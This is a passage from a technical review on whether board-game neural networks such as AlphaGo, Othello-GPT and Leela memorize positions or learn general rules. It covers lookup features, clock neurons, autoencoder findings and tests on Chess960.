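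### When it pays to look up an exact position

The accounting at the start of this section also shows where a lookup feature is worthwhile. The next table compares four features in a training set of 10 million chess games of 80 plies each, with duplicates kept. The shares for the two lookup features follow from the size of the set, but the other shares and all the reductions in error are invented.

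| Feature | Share of samples where active | Average error removed | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the starting position | 1.25% | 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| Lookup of a middlegame position seen once | 1 in 800 million | 0.2 | 0.00000000025 |
| Co-occurrence feature for a castled king | 30% | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Phase feature based on the move number | 100% | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A lookup feature for the starting position can compete with the broader features, but one for a typical middlegame position is almost useless. Exact lookup should therefore occur mostly for early opening positions in training sets that keep duplicates, and co-occurrence features are more likely in middlegames.

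The time needed to memorize examples also favours memorizing common positions and learning rules for the rest. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) measured when generative models begin to reproduce their training examples. In its set-up, memorization began at around 10,000 updates per example, almost regardless of how difficult the rule behind the examples was. A larger dataset delayed memorization and left time to learn harder rules. With 1,024 or 2,048 examples, the models memorized before they could learn one of the harder rules, but with 4,000 or more they learned it. If the same threshold applied to Othello-GPT, one pass through its 20 million random games would lead it to memorize typical sequences of up to five plies. The threshold comes from a very different kind of model, though, so only the general relation, that examples repeated more often are memorized sooner, is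 likely to carry over.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) compared the two kinds of learning within a single network. Each training example contained a grid of numbers that followed a common rule and a short random string that the network could only memorize. With enough examples, the network fitted the grid before the string, even though the string was much shorter. The paper also suggests that a network may fit individually whatever its current rule doesn't explain. A chess network could similarly learn a general preference for developing pieces and store a few opening moves that break it. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) treats this combination as normal, since many tasks require both rules and individual facts.

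### Network size, regularization and architecture

A larger network has room for more detectors and more general principles. When Silver and colleagues increased the number of filters in each layer of AlphaGo's policy network from 128 to 256, its accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points on the training set and 1.3 on the test set. So some of the extra capacity went into patterns that held only in the training games, but most of the gain carried over to new games.

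AlphaZero's loss includes a regularization penalty on the squared weights, so a feature has to reduce the error by more than its weights add to the penalty. This should discourage lookup features for rare positions, but it also discourages a principle that matters only in rare positions. In the odd-or-even task, Chou and Hoang quadrupled the weight decay at the 90% setting. Of the 30 two-layer networks, 21 still solved the task at some point, but 15 of those later fell back almost to the shortcut.

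Architecture affects which positions can share a detector. A convolutional network such as AlphaGo's applies the same small filters at every point of the board, so a filter that recognizes a capturing shape in one corner also recognizes it in the centre and learns from examples in both places. A shape that is rare at any one point can therefore be common enough overall to be worth detecting. A network with separate weights for each square has to learn the shape again for every location, and it can more easily learn that a piece on a particular square is good.

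A convolutional network could still learn features for particular squares, such as "king on g1" in chess. AlphaGo's policy network ends with a separate adjustable bias for each point, and its value network has a late layer with separate weights for each point. Filters can also detect the edge of the board, because the network fills the area outside it with zeros, and several layers can combine this information to determine a location.

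Go has eight symmetries, and programmers can force each filter to treat all eight orientations alike. Silver and colleagues note that this may help small networks but harms larger ones, because it stops the intermediate layers from identifying specific asymmetric patterns. They instead trained on all eight versions of each position, which spreads the examples evenly across orientations without restricting the filters.

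Chess offers fewer opportunities for sharing. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, points out that a pawn on d4 makes a very different position from a pawn on e4, and that simple tables of piece values by square work reasonably well. Du conjectures that a network might learn much of chess by memorizing specific positions, while the larger board and single type of piece in Go favour general algorithms. Du studied Leela Zero, a Go network modelled on AlphaGo Zero, rather than a chess network.

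Even in Go, sharing a filter across the board doesn't make a skill fully general. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on whether a friendly stone lies in the group's path. Du found that Leela Zero judged ladders much less accurately when they started out shorter or longer than the two lengths used in the main tests. Du attributes the problem with long ladders to their rarity in training games, since players almost never play ladders out. A commenter on Du's post who has trained Go networks described a similar problem with counting the liberties of large groups. The commenter thinks that networks build up layers of heuristics that nearly always work, and that the remaining cases are too rare for training to correct them all.

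### AlphaGo's value network

AlphaGo's value network is the clearest measured case of a board-game network learning to recognize its training data. Silver and colleagues first trained it on whole games between strong players from the KGS Go server. The dataset's 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, so each result was the target for about 184 closely related positions. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set. The network had memorized the results of games instead of learning to judge new positions.

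They then generated more than 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game. For each game, they picked a number *U* at random from 1 to 450. The policy network trained on human games chose the first *U* − 1 moves, and the next move was a random legal one. A stronger policy network, improved through self-play, finished the game for both sides. The position just after the random move went into the dataset, together with the game's final result. Training on this set gave errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions. The gap between the two errors shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, even though training went through the positions about 53 times.

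A feature that recognized one particular game could improve the estimate in every position from that game in the human set, but in only one position in the new set. This fits the frequency-weighted account well, with the game as the repeated unit instead of the position. But the new set also had nearly 190 times as many independent results, different players and a random move in every game. And because the two test errors come from different kinds of games, the fall from 0.37 to 0.234 doesn't measure how much better the network would judge the same positions.

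Other remedies still train on whole games. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), which introduced AlphaGo Zero, combining the policy and value networks and giving the value error a low weight also prevented this overfitting. In a mailing-list post, *Training a policy network is simple*, a Go programmer reports that value networks overfit very easily unless they also have to predict the final territory. Both remedies give the network something to predict besides the result, which suggests that giving every position in a game the same target was a large part of the problem, although neither report isolates that effect.

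The experiment doesn't show what happens with frequent positions. Taking one position per game doesn't stop openings from recurring across games. In more than 60,000 of the self-play games, the random move should have come first, which allows only 361 different positions. Silver and colleagues describe their positions as distinct, so they may have removed such repeats, but common shapes and opening patterns would remain. A small gap between training and test error doesn't rule out features that depend on these patterns, because the test positions come from the same kind of games. In the invented example, the detector would score 90.5% on both sets and still fail in half of the rare positions.

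### Rare cases worth memorizing

Memorization can also improve performance on new data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) counts a training label as memorized if the network predicts it well after training on the full set but would be unlikely to predict it if that example were left out. The argument applies to data made up of many small groups whose frequencies have a long tail, so that some groups appear only once in a training set of *n* examples. Remembering the label of such an example helps if its group has a true frequency of around 1/*n*, because about one in every *n* new examples will belong to that group, but it is almost useless if the group is far rarer. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorize both.

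Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/*n* to its expected error, and ignoring all of them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The popularity of chess openings follows a similar law, so a network may need to memorize the right reply to many rare opening traps to predict moves well. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare cases can also help with new combinations of them.

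This seems to conflict with the AlphaGo result, where memorization did harm. The difference may be how reliable the labels are. Feldman accounts for wrong labels by multiplying the benefit of memorizing by a margin κ, which measures how much more likely the observed label is to be right than any other. In an even Go opening, the result of one game is very weak evidence of who stood better, so κ is close to zero. Stockfish's estimate of a sharp chess position is much more reliable, so memorizing it could be worthwhile. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* likewise warns that memorization may make a model worse when many labels are wrong. It adds that the theory's relevance to more typical datasets is unclear.

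Feldman's theory also measures error on new examples from the training distribution. Memorizing an example can reduce this error because the stored answer also applies to other members of the same group, which the theory assumes all have the same label. In chess, however, positions that look alike can need different moves, as in the earlier Ruy Lopez example.

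## What has been found inside Othello and chess networks

In 2024, researchers reverse-engineering Othello-GPT found neurons that respond more to the move number than to the moves themselves, and named them clock neurons. This version of the network was trained on random legal games, so player preference did not make any opening common in its training data. Features tied to one opening or line of play have been harder to establish, and the lookup features reported in a chess network have several other possible explanations.

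### Clock neurons

Othello-GPT has a learned vector for each place in the move list, and the group found signs that the clock neurons respond to these vectors. The neurons could therefore get the move number from the vectors, without counting discs.

The move number is useful because an Othello board fills outwards from the four discs in the centre. A corner can't be legal in the first few moves, but it becomes more likely to be legal later. We can calculate the benefit exactly at the second ply, where White's three legal replies come from the same six squares whichever of the four first moves Black plays. A network that gave equal probability to all 60 playable squares would have a cross-entropy of ln 60 ≈ 4.09. Using only the move number, it could divide the probability among the six squares and reach ln 6 ≈ 1.79. Using Black's move as well, it could reach ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The move number alone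 provides about 77% of the possible improvement.

The group suggested that clock neurons raise or lower the probability of each square depending on the stage of the game, but they listed how the network uses these neurons as an open question.

Popular openings can't explain the clock neurons, because the training games didn't have any. The games do all share a starting position and gain one disc per ply. Some of what a clock neuron can contribute follows from these rules and holds in every game, such as corners being illegal at the start. The rest depends on how the games are played. Random players often move next to a corner and let the opponent take it, while experts usually avoid this, so a corner is probably legal earlier in random games. A clock neuron fitted to random games might then push the network's predictions too far toward corners early in an expert game. This would be a spurious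 phase feature, but it would cause errors only if the rest of the network failed to correct it using the board position.

### Neurons that match patterns on the board

The same group found many neurons that do respond to the arrangement of discs on the board. A move can trap enemy discs in up to eight directions, and the group counted 1,036 patterns, each a combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. This total seems to include 76 patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can play, which leaves 960 that can make a move legal.

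The group compared neurons with patterns using the F1 score, which combines precision (how often a pattern is present when the neuron fires) with recall (how often the neuron fires when the pattern is present). A perfect match scores 1. Across 60,000 board states, 610 neurons matched a group of patterns with a score above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6 alone (counting the first layer as 0), neurons whose patterns all allow the same move covered 75.2% of the patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction on the neurons, the share rose to 90.6%.

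In layers 3 to 6, switching off one of these neurons when its pattern was present lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and raised the probability of other squares by 0.03%. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability of the move by 15%, so these neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves. The group thinks this is because training on random games rewards the network for giving all legal moves the same probability.

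These neurons are very different from lookup features. The shortest pattern needs only an empty square, an enemy disc and one of the player's own discs. The other 61 squares can hold anything, so the neuron also works in positions that never occurred in training. Frequency could still affect which patterns the network learns well, because a row of six enemy discs is much rarer than a single disc and each pattern is tied to particular squares.

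Some of the network's other rules are less exact. One neuron in layer 1 fires when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It does this regardless of who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and the network then needs more layers to get the colours right. The network also tends to give illegal squares next to a disc more probability than other illegal squares. A legal move must be next to a disc, but not every square next to a disc is legal, so the group suspects that the network uses adjacency as a rough guide. Both rules are co-occurrence features in the sense used here, though later layers usually correct their mistakes.

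In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. The questions could be about who owned a square, where the last disc was placed and which discs it flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7).

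Singh and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these neurons as the trees describe. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first. Outside the central 4×4 block, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where the first pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% where the second did. The effect is fairly specific to the first pattern, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability. They conclude that the network has other ways of predicting legal moves that their trees miss.

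The clock neurons may be among the neurons that the trees don't explain. The trees had no access to the move number, and four checks of individual squares can only approximate it. For example, if a neuron started to fire at ply 40, such a tree would predict its activity poorly even if the neuron followed the move number perfectly.

A bachelor's thesis project found mild evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT works rule by rule when it decides which discs a move turns over. The student defined each rule by a direction, the number of discs to turn over and the disc at the far end, and assigned neurons to each rule according to their average activations. In each position, the student left the neurons for the rules that applied unchanged and set all the others to their average values. In most layers, this reproduced the intact network's decisions no better than setting every neuron to its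 average. It did better only in later layers, where many neurons had been left unchanged. The student tested just one set of rules, used a fairly loose criterion for assigning neurons, and did not exclude a programming error.

The two results are compatible. Singh and colleagues removed only a few neurons, so their test shows that these neurons contribute. The student removed nearly everything except the chosen neurons, which tests whether they are enough on their own.

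### Endgame detectors on a smaller board

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) reports more features related to game phase. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on random games on a 6×6 board, where a game lasts about 32 moves. When a position had n legal moves, Zhang checked the model's n highest-ranked moves, and 99.62% of these were legal overall. For each layer, Zhang fitted a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, a similar dictionary that replaces part of the layer and computes its output. Zhang then used decision trees to predict when each dictionary entry was active, given about 700 properties, including the number of discs, the game phase and the last few moves.

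One dictionary entry in layer 1 is active when there are at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves (F1 0.959). In the example game, its activation rose from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0 at move 32. An entry in layer 2 is active when all four corners and three of the edges are full, which happened only at the last move. The dictionary contained 29 duplicates of this entry.

An entry in layer 0 could easily look like an opening feature to someone who watched it in only one game. In the example game, it was active from the start until the sixth move. The tree shows that it is active as long as neither of two particular squares has been played. These are two of the four possible first moves, so the entry would switch off immediately in about half of all random games.

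It is also hard to tell whether the endgame detectors respond to the move number or to the board, because the number of discs nearly always indicates how many moves have been played. The exception is a pass, which Zhang's network receives as a move although it adds no disc. Comparing games with and without a pass could therefore show which one a detector follows.

The high F1 scores may also make rare features, such as the full-board detector, look much more exact than they are. Zhang fitted the trees to balanced samples of positions where an entry was active and positions where it was not, and the scores would be inflated if the validation samples were balanced too. Suppose an entry is active in 1% of all positions, and its tree is right 99% of the time whether or not the entry is active. On a balanced sample, the F1 score is 0.99. On ordinary games, there are as many false alarms as correct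 detections, so precision falls to 50% and the F1 score to 0.66.

Zhang did not switch off any of these three entries. Interventions on other entries had the effects their rules predicted, but Zhang tested them all on the same game. In one, Zhang swapped the activations of two entries that record which square was just played, so that they indicated a move that had not been made. The probability of the move that would be legal only after this false move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

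Another intervention improved the predictions. After three moves, the model gave 19.6% of its probability to a square that already held a disc. Switching off one entry in layer 1, which follows a complicated rule based on past moves and the board, cut this to 6.2% and raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. The position is probably too common for a spurious feature to be the explanation, although switching one off where it fails should improve predictions in this way. There are only 56 possible three-ply sequences, so tens of thousands of the roughly 5 million training games should have begun with this one. A network that accurate overall is unlikely to have learned such a familiar position so badly. The error may instead come from the transcoder, which only approximates the layer it replaces.

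### Lookup features in a chess autoencoder

The evidence for lookup features comes from chess. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) looked for features of Leela that distinguish good plans from bad ones. Poupart generated one good continuation and several worse ones from each starting position, or root, then gave the autoencoder Leela's activations for the root together with those for a later position in one of the continuations.

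Poupart divided the dictionary of 2,048 features into two sets. The *c*-features should describe what two continuations from the same root have in common, and the *d*-features should describe how they differ. An extra term in the training loss enforces this:

‖*c*⁺ − *c*⁻‖₁ + ‖*d*⁺ ⊙ *d*⁻‖₁,

where + marks the good continuation and − a worse one. The first part penalizes any difference between the *c*-features of the two continuations. The second multiplies the *d*-features of the two continuations entry by entry, so it penalizes a *d*-feature that is active in both. Another term requires the *c*-features to reconstruct the root on their own.

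To measure how widely each feature responds, Poupart used the entropy of its activity,

*H* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the feature's activity that falls in continuation *i*, which Poupart calls a trajectory. A feature active in only one trajectory has an entropy of 0. The average was 2.81 for *c*-features and 3.24 for *d*-features. The same measure applied to the squares of the board gave a smaller difference, 2.18 against 2.33. Poupart concluded that *c*-features had overfitted certain trajectories and described such features as acting like lookup tables. The published example is active on almost every square of one board and on none of another.

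Memorised openings didn't cause this result. Poupart took the positions from about 20,000 games in the archives of TCEC, a championship for chess programs, and left out the prepared opening moves and at least the first 20 plies. The games Leela learned from were not filtered this way, so Leela may have lookup features for openings that the autoencoder could not have revealed.

The features also come from the dictionary of an autoencoder, which can learn a direction that helps reconstruct one group of activations even if Leela does not use that direction as a unit. Poupart did not switch off these features inside Leela, so there is no evidence that they affect its moves.

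The repeated roots may be responsible. Each root appears with several continuations, so the autoencoder trains on far fewer distinct roots than examples. This resembles the AlphaGo value network that memorized game results because it was trained on many positions from each game. The roots are also related to each other, since about 220,000 of them came from 20,000 games, or around eleven per game. But there were roughly 200,000 training roots and only 2,048 features, so even with one root per feature, the dictionary could store only about 1% of them. Repetition also favors no particular root, because every root is repeated.

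Another difficulty with memorization as the explanation is that Poupart calculated the entropies on unseen positions, where a feature that had stored one training root should stay inactive. Such a feature might still respond if the test set contained other positions from the same games. Poupart describes the positions as a random sample, so this could happen unless whole games were kept apart. The networks also receive the seven previous boards along with the current one, so two positions a few plies apart share much of their input.

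Something other than lookup may explain the lower entropy of the *c*-features. A feature that describes only the root is active for all of that root's continuations or for none of them, while a *d*-feature can be active in a few continuations from many roots. This could make *c*-feature activity more uneven even if each feature responds to a general property. Rare features also tend to have low entropy, and 153 *c*-features but no *d*-features were active less than 0.1% of the time. If a feature responds to an unusual combination of pieces that occurs in only one test game, it will look like a lookup feature for that game. When Poupart clustered the samples using each set of features, the entropies over trajectories were nearly the same, at 0.57 and 0.62.

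The repeated roots may have produced the lookup features, but the features might have appeared without them. An experiment could test this by using each root only once, keeping training and test games separate, and counting the features that still respond to a single trajectory. If any remained, switching them off in Leela would show whether they affect its play.

### Newer studies of chess networks

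Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network with 15 layers. They replaced the computation in each layer with sparse dictionaries containing almost half a million features in total. They interpreted each feature from the squares where it was most active, then wrote a rule for it and measured how well the rule fitted. Their published list contains 21 features, which respond to things such as pieces, captures, checks, possible moves and the network's estimate of the result. None responds to an opening or a game phase, but the list is not exhaustive, so this is weak evidence that such features are absent.

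A feature may also depend on conditions that its rule omits. One feature responds to squares of the same colour as the player's own king. It never fired on a square of the wrong colour, but it fired on only 8.6% of the squares that fitted the rule. Lin and colleagues attribute such low figures to several narrower features sharing one broad property. The condition that limits this feature is unknown, but it could be a kind of pawn structure, a stage of the game or something else. A simple first test would be to measure the firing rate separately for openings, middlegames and endgames.

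If phase features turn up in Leela, they won't necessarily come from repeated positions. Poupart notes that the networks in that study have a third output, which predicts how many moves are left in the game, so training directly rewards them for representing how far the game has gone.

Some studies exclude the positions where opening features would be most visible. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. They trained their autoencoder without the first ten plies of each game, so it could not have found features for the earliest moves.

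*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* used a much narrower selection, keeping about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In these puzzles, the square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing Leela's activations on that square in layer 10 with those from a slightly different board lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares of the first move and the board edit, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55.

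This is good evidence that Leela does more than look up familiar positions. But the selection was meant to find positions that require looking ahead, and it excluded nearly all others. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. Leela may look ahead in such puzzles and still use lookup features in familiar openings.

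### How the choice of positions can mislead

Interpreting a feature from the positions where it is most active works poorly when some positions are much more common than others. Suppose a feature responds whenever a bishop pins a knight to the king, and is slightly more active in one popular opening position than elsewhere. If that position occurs 1,000 times in the sample, its copies will fill the top 16 examples, the number Poupart inspected for some features. The feature will look specific to the opening, although it responds to pins throughout the game. Removing duplicates helps, but neighbouring positions from the same opening can still fill the list.

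A better sample takes a few examples from each opening and phase, including positions where the feature is only moderately active. Researchers should also look for positions that have the suggested property but leave the feature inactive. They can then edit boards to distinguish between the remaining explanations. The next table shows how four hypothetical features would respond to variations on a familiar opening position with White castled kingside.

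| Board | Lookup of the exact position | Opening phase | King on g1 | Safe king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar position | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Black's a-pawn moved one square | Inactive | Active | Active | Active |
| White's king exposed to attack on g1 | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |
| An endgame with a safe king on g1 | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Active |
| An opening position with a safe king on c1 | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Active |

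The familiar position alone can't distinguish the four features, but every pair differs on at least one of the other boards. A real lookup feature might still activate after small changes to the position, so several edits of increasing size would be more informative than one.

Editing a position is harder when a network also receives past positions, as Leela usually does. If a researcher removes a pawn from the current board only, the past positions no longer match it. The feature might then switch off because of the mismatch, or stay active because the older boards still show the familiar opening. The fine-tuned copy of Leela in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* avoids this problem because it doesn't use past positions, but it therefore can't reveal a feature that depends on them. For Othello-GPT, the equivalent test is to reach the same board by a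 different order of moves and check whether the feature stays active.

Lin and colleagues studied a position where White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave another move a higher one. When they removed White's pawn on g2, which stood in front of the king and had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91.7%. It rose almost as much, to 90.6%, when they left the pawn on the board but ablated (switched off) the feature that detects it.

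Lin and colleagues infer that the network overvalued defence. This resembles the preference for safe play that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela's late layers. But the pawn also protected White's queen on h3, so the network may have been reacting to the queen's safety instead of the king's. Lin and colleagues tested part of this explanation by suppressing a feature linked to exchanging queens, which raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 points. They examined the effect in one position and did not connect it to how often such positions occur in training.

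Experiments that remove or amplify features need a control, because disturbing a network can change its output for unrelated reasons. Jiao and colleagues amplified features in Maia-2 and used random features as the control. They tested positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. In the lowest rating band, amplifying features related to the relevant chess concept raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. Linear probes could detect the concepts about equally well at every rating, so the network had the information even when its move did not reflect it.

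If removing a feature has little effect, the network may still use it, because other features may do the same job. When Lin and colleagues cut the connections that carried information about White's bishop to h7, the probability of checkmate fell only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Reversing the contributions of the three features involved, instead of removing them, reduced it to 0.7%. Zhang similarly found that switching off the entries for one square's contents changed the predictions in layer 4 but had almost no effect in layers 2 and 3.

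To identify a spurious feature, researchers would have to ablate it and compare the effects in familiar and rare positions. Removing a spurious feature should make the network less accurate in familiar positions and more accurate in rare ones, while removing a feature for a sound principle should make it less accurate in both. Neither Zhang's endgame detectors nor Poupart's lookup features have been tested this way.

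## How chess models play when the position is unfamiliar

Most of the evidence about rare positions comes from giving a trained model positions unlike those it learned from, then measuring how well it plays or how well a probe still works. This is simpler but less direct than switching features off in familiar and rare positions. Several of the tests with unfamiliar positions use Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. The pawns start on their usual squares, and the pieces move and win as usual, so general principles should carry over while memorized openings should not.

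Castling works differently in Chess960. The king can start anywhere between the two rooks but still castles to the c-file or g-file, so it sometimes crosses more squares than in standard chess. Standard games contain no such moves, so some mistakes that a network trained on them makes in Chess960 could come from the unfamiliar rule rather than from features that are spurious in the sense used here.

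### Concept probes in Chess960

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six strategic concepts inside the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on ChessBench. One is the knight outpost, a square where a knight is hard to drive away. For standard chess, they used a published collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 annotated 240 positions from high-level games, 40 per concept.

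Their most accurate probe, the concept vector, is a direction *v* that should give boards with the concept a higher score than boards without it. They found it by minimizing

λ‖*v*‖₁ + mean of max(0, *v*·*r*⁻ − *v*·*r*⁺),

where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are one layer's activations for a board with the concept and a board without it. The first term pushes most of the 1,024 entries of *v* to zero, so the probe relies on only a few of them. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

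| Concept | Fitted and tested on standard chess | Fitted on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Fitted and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.29 | 76.53 | 74.20 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.60 | 75.83 | 68.65 |
| Centre control | 77.19 | 72.91 | 74.60 |
| Knight outposts | 83.60 | 72.36 | 72.49 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.33 | 71.25 | 65.61 |
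| Pawn play in the centre | 85.68 | 74.59 | 76.46 |

Lomasov and colleagues write that probe accuracy drops by 10 to 20% from standard chess to Chess960, and they conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. Their results show smaller drops. They also tried logistic regression and a small neural network as probes, and across all three methods and six concepts, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. As a share of the original accuracy, no drop exceeds 15%.

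A probe can also fail in Chess960 when the network's concept still works, because the probe may have learned something that usually accompanies the concept. If outposts in the standard positions usually come with a certain pawn formation that is less common in the Chess960 positions, a probe that relies on this formation becomes less accurate there. The spurious feature would then be in the probe and would not affect the network's play.

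Fitting new probes on Chess960 positions should avoid this problem, because a new probe can find the concept without relying on the features that usually accompany it in standard chess. The new concept vectors averaged 72.0% accuracy, slightly below the 73.9% of the transferred ones and well below the 82.1% in standard chess. The drop from standard chess therefore seems to come from the network rather than the probes. But with the five-fold cross-validation that Lomasov and colleagues used, each new probe was trained on only about 192 positions, of which about 32 illustrated the concept. Fitting probes on an equally small set of standard positions would show how much the lack of data reduces accuracy.

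The pattern across concepts is also inconclusive. Centre control dropped least with every method, and knight outposts and pawn play in the centre dropped most. Shuffling the knights would plausibly disturb a detector for outposts, but pawns start on the same squares in both games, so it is less clear why pawn play should drop as much. The two collections may simply differ in game phase or in how the experts applied the labels.

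Low probe accuracy also doesn't imply weak play. In standard chess, accuracy fell from 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 to 50–65% in layer 15, even though the later layers produce the network's strong moves. The early layers are close to the raw input, so their probes may be reading pawn and knight positions almost directly from the board. Researchers have to examine a network's moves to find out whether it plays worse in Chess960.

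### Legal moves and good moves on unusual boards

Mészáros and colleagues trained a network of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move on about 525 million ChessBench boards. They first removed the small share of boards that can arise only after a promotion, so the network never saw them in training. The network could choose any of 1,968 moves, legal or not. The table gives the percentage of its choices that were legal and the percentage that matched Stockfish's best move.

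| Test positions | Legal | Same as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Familiar positions from games | 100 | 56.3 |
| Puzzles that require an earlier promotion | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45 | 22.7 |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

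In a Chess960 starting position, at most 20 of the 1,968 moves are legal, so a random choice would be legal about 1% of the time. A table of familiar positions could not produce these results either, so the network clearly learned much about how the pieces move that carries over to new arrangements.

Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret. Boards that require a promotion are equally new in puzzles and in ordinary games, but agreement falls by only 3 points in puzzles and by about 26 in games. A puzzle normally has one good move, while a player with an extra queen may have ten winning moves, and choosing a different one from Stockfish is not a mistake. The training labels add to this problem because Ruoss and colleagues counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning and broke ties between moves arbitrarily. In many winning positions, the network therefore learned from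 a more or less random choice among good moves.

The network's first moves in Chess960 look more like the effect of a spurious feature. Across the 959 nonstandard starting positions, the network advanced the d-pawn two squares in 360 and the c-pawn two squares in 335, or 72% combined. Stockfish made these moves in only 28% of the positions and spread its choices over all eight pawns. The network would play this way if it responded to the untouched row of pawns with a familiar opening move.

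The network's moves still depend on the pieces behind the pawns. Its move matched Stockfish's in 22.7% of positions, compared with about 12% if it had played each move as often as it did but without regard to the arrangement. Advancing a central pawn is also reasonable in most arrangements, and the network's move was among Stockfish's top five 66% of the time.

The published counts leave 34 positions, the same number in which the network's move was illegal. It would be useful to know how many of these moves are legal from the standard starting position. If the network chose the knight move from g1 to f3 when a bishop stood on g1, that would be good evidence of a lookup feature that responds too broadly.

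### Playing strength in Chess960

Ruoss and colleagues tested the smallest of their three main networks, which has 9 million parameters, on Chess960. Playing on Lichess, mostly against other programs, it had a blitz rating of 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues say the 270-million-parameter network they studied has a similarly large drop, but Ruoss and colleagues give no Chess960 rating for that network.

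Mészáros and colleagues ran two tournaments between their larger network and Stockfish at its five lowest levels, where added noise makes the engine play worse. Each pair of players played 100 games. The ratings in each tournament average zero, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 |
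| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 |
| Network | 88 | −110 |

The network was 105 points above the average of the five Stockfish levels in standard chess but 132 points below it in Chess960, a loss of about 237 points. Measured against each level separately, the loss is between 224 and 253 points. This assumes that each Stockfish level is equally strong in both games, which seems reasonable because Stockfish searches the same way in both.

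The network's preference for central pawn moves can't explain the loss, because the network did not play the openings. The standard games began from well-known opening lines, and the Chess960 games began after full-strength Stockfish had played ten moves for each side. So the network was weaker in positions that had developed sensibly from an unusual start. It may still have benefited in standard chess from having learned how the openings usually continue. Its rate of illegal moves was also higher in Chess960, at 0.64% compared with 0.08% in standard games.

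On Lichess, however, the same network had almost equal ratings, 1550 in standard bullet chess (very fast games) and 1571 in Chess960, each from 100 games. The two results are compatible because Lichess rates each variant separately. A player's Chess960 rating depends only on results against other Chess960 players, so it would not change if everyone were 237 points weaker in that variant.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that something like this happened, since people also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns. This can only be part of the explanation, because the opponents were other programs in 86% of the standard games and 43% of the Chess960 games. Draws may also contribute. The network's input is only the current board, so it can't detect when it is repeating a position, and a third repetition leads to a draw. It drew 41% of its standard games on Lichess and 14% of its Chess960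 games. If many of those draws came from winning positions, the standard rating underestimates how well it plays.

The Chess960 rating is also hard to reconcile with the results behind it. The network scored 30% against opponents whose ratings averaged 2041. If every opponent had been rated 2041, that score would correspond to a rating of about 1890. Either the opponents varied widely in strength or the rating had not settled. The tournament is better evidence because the network faced the same five opponents under the same conditions in both games.

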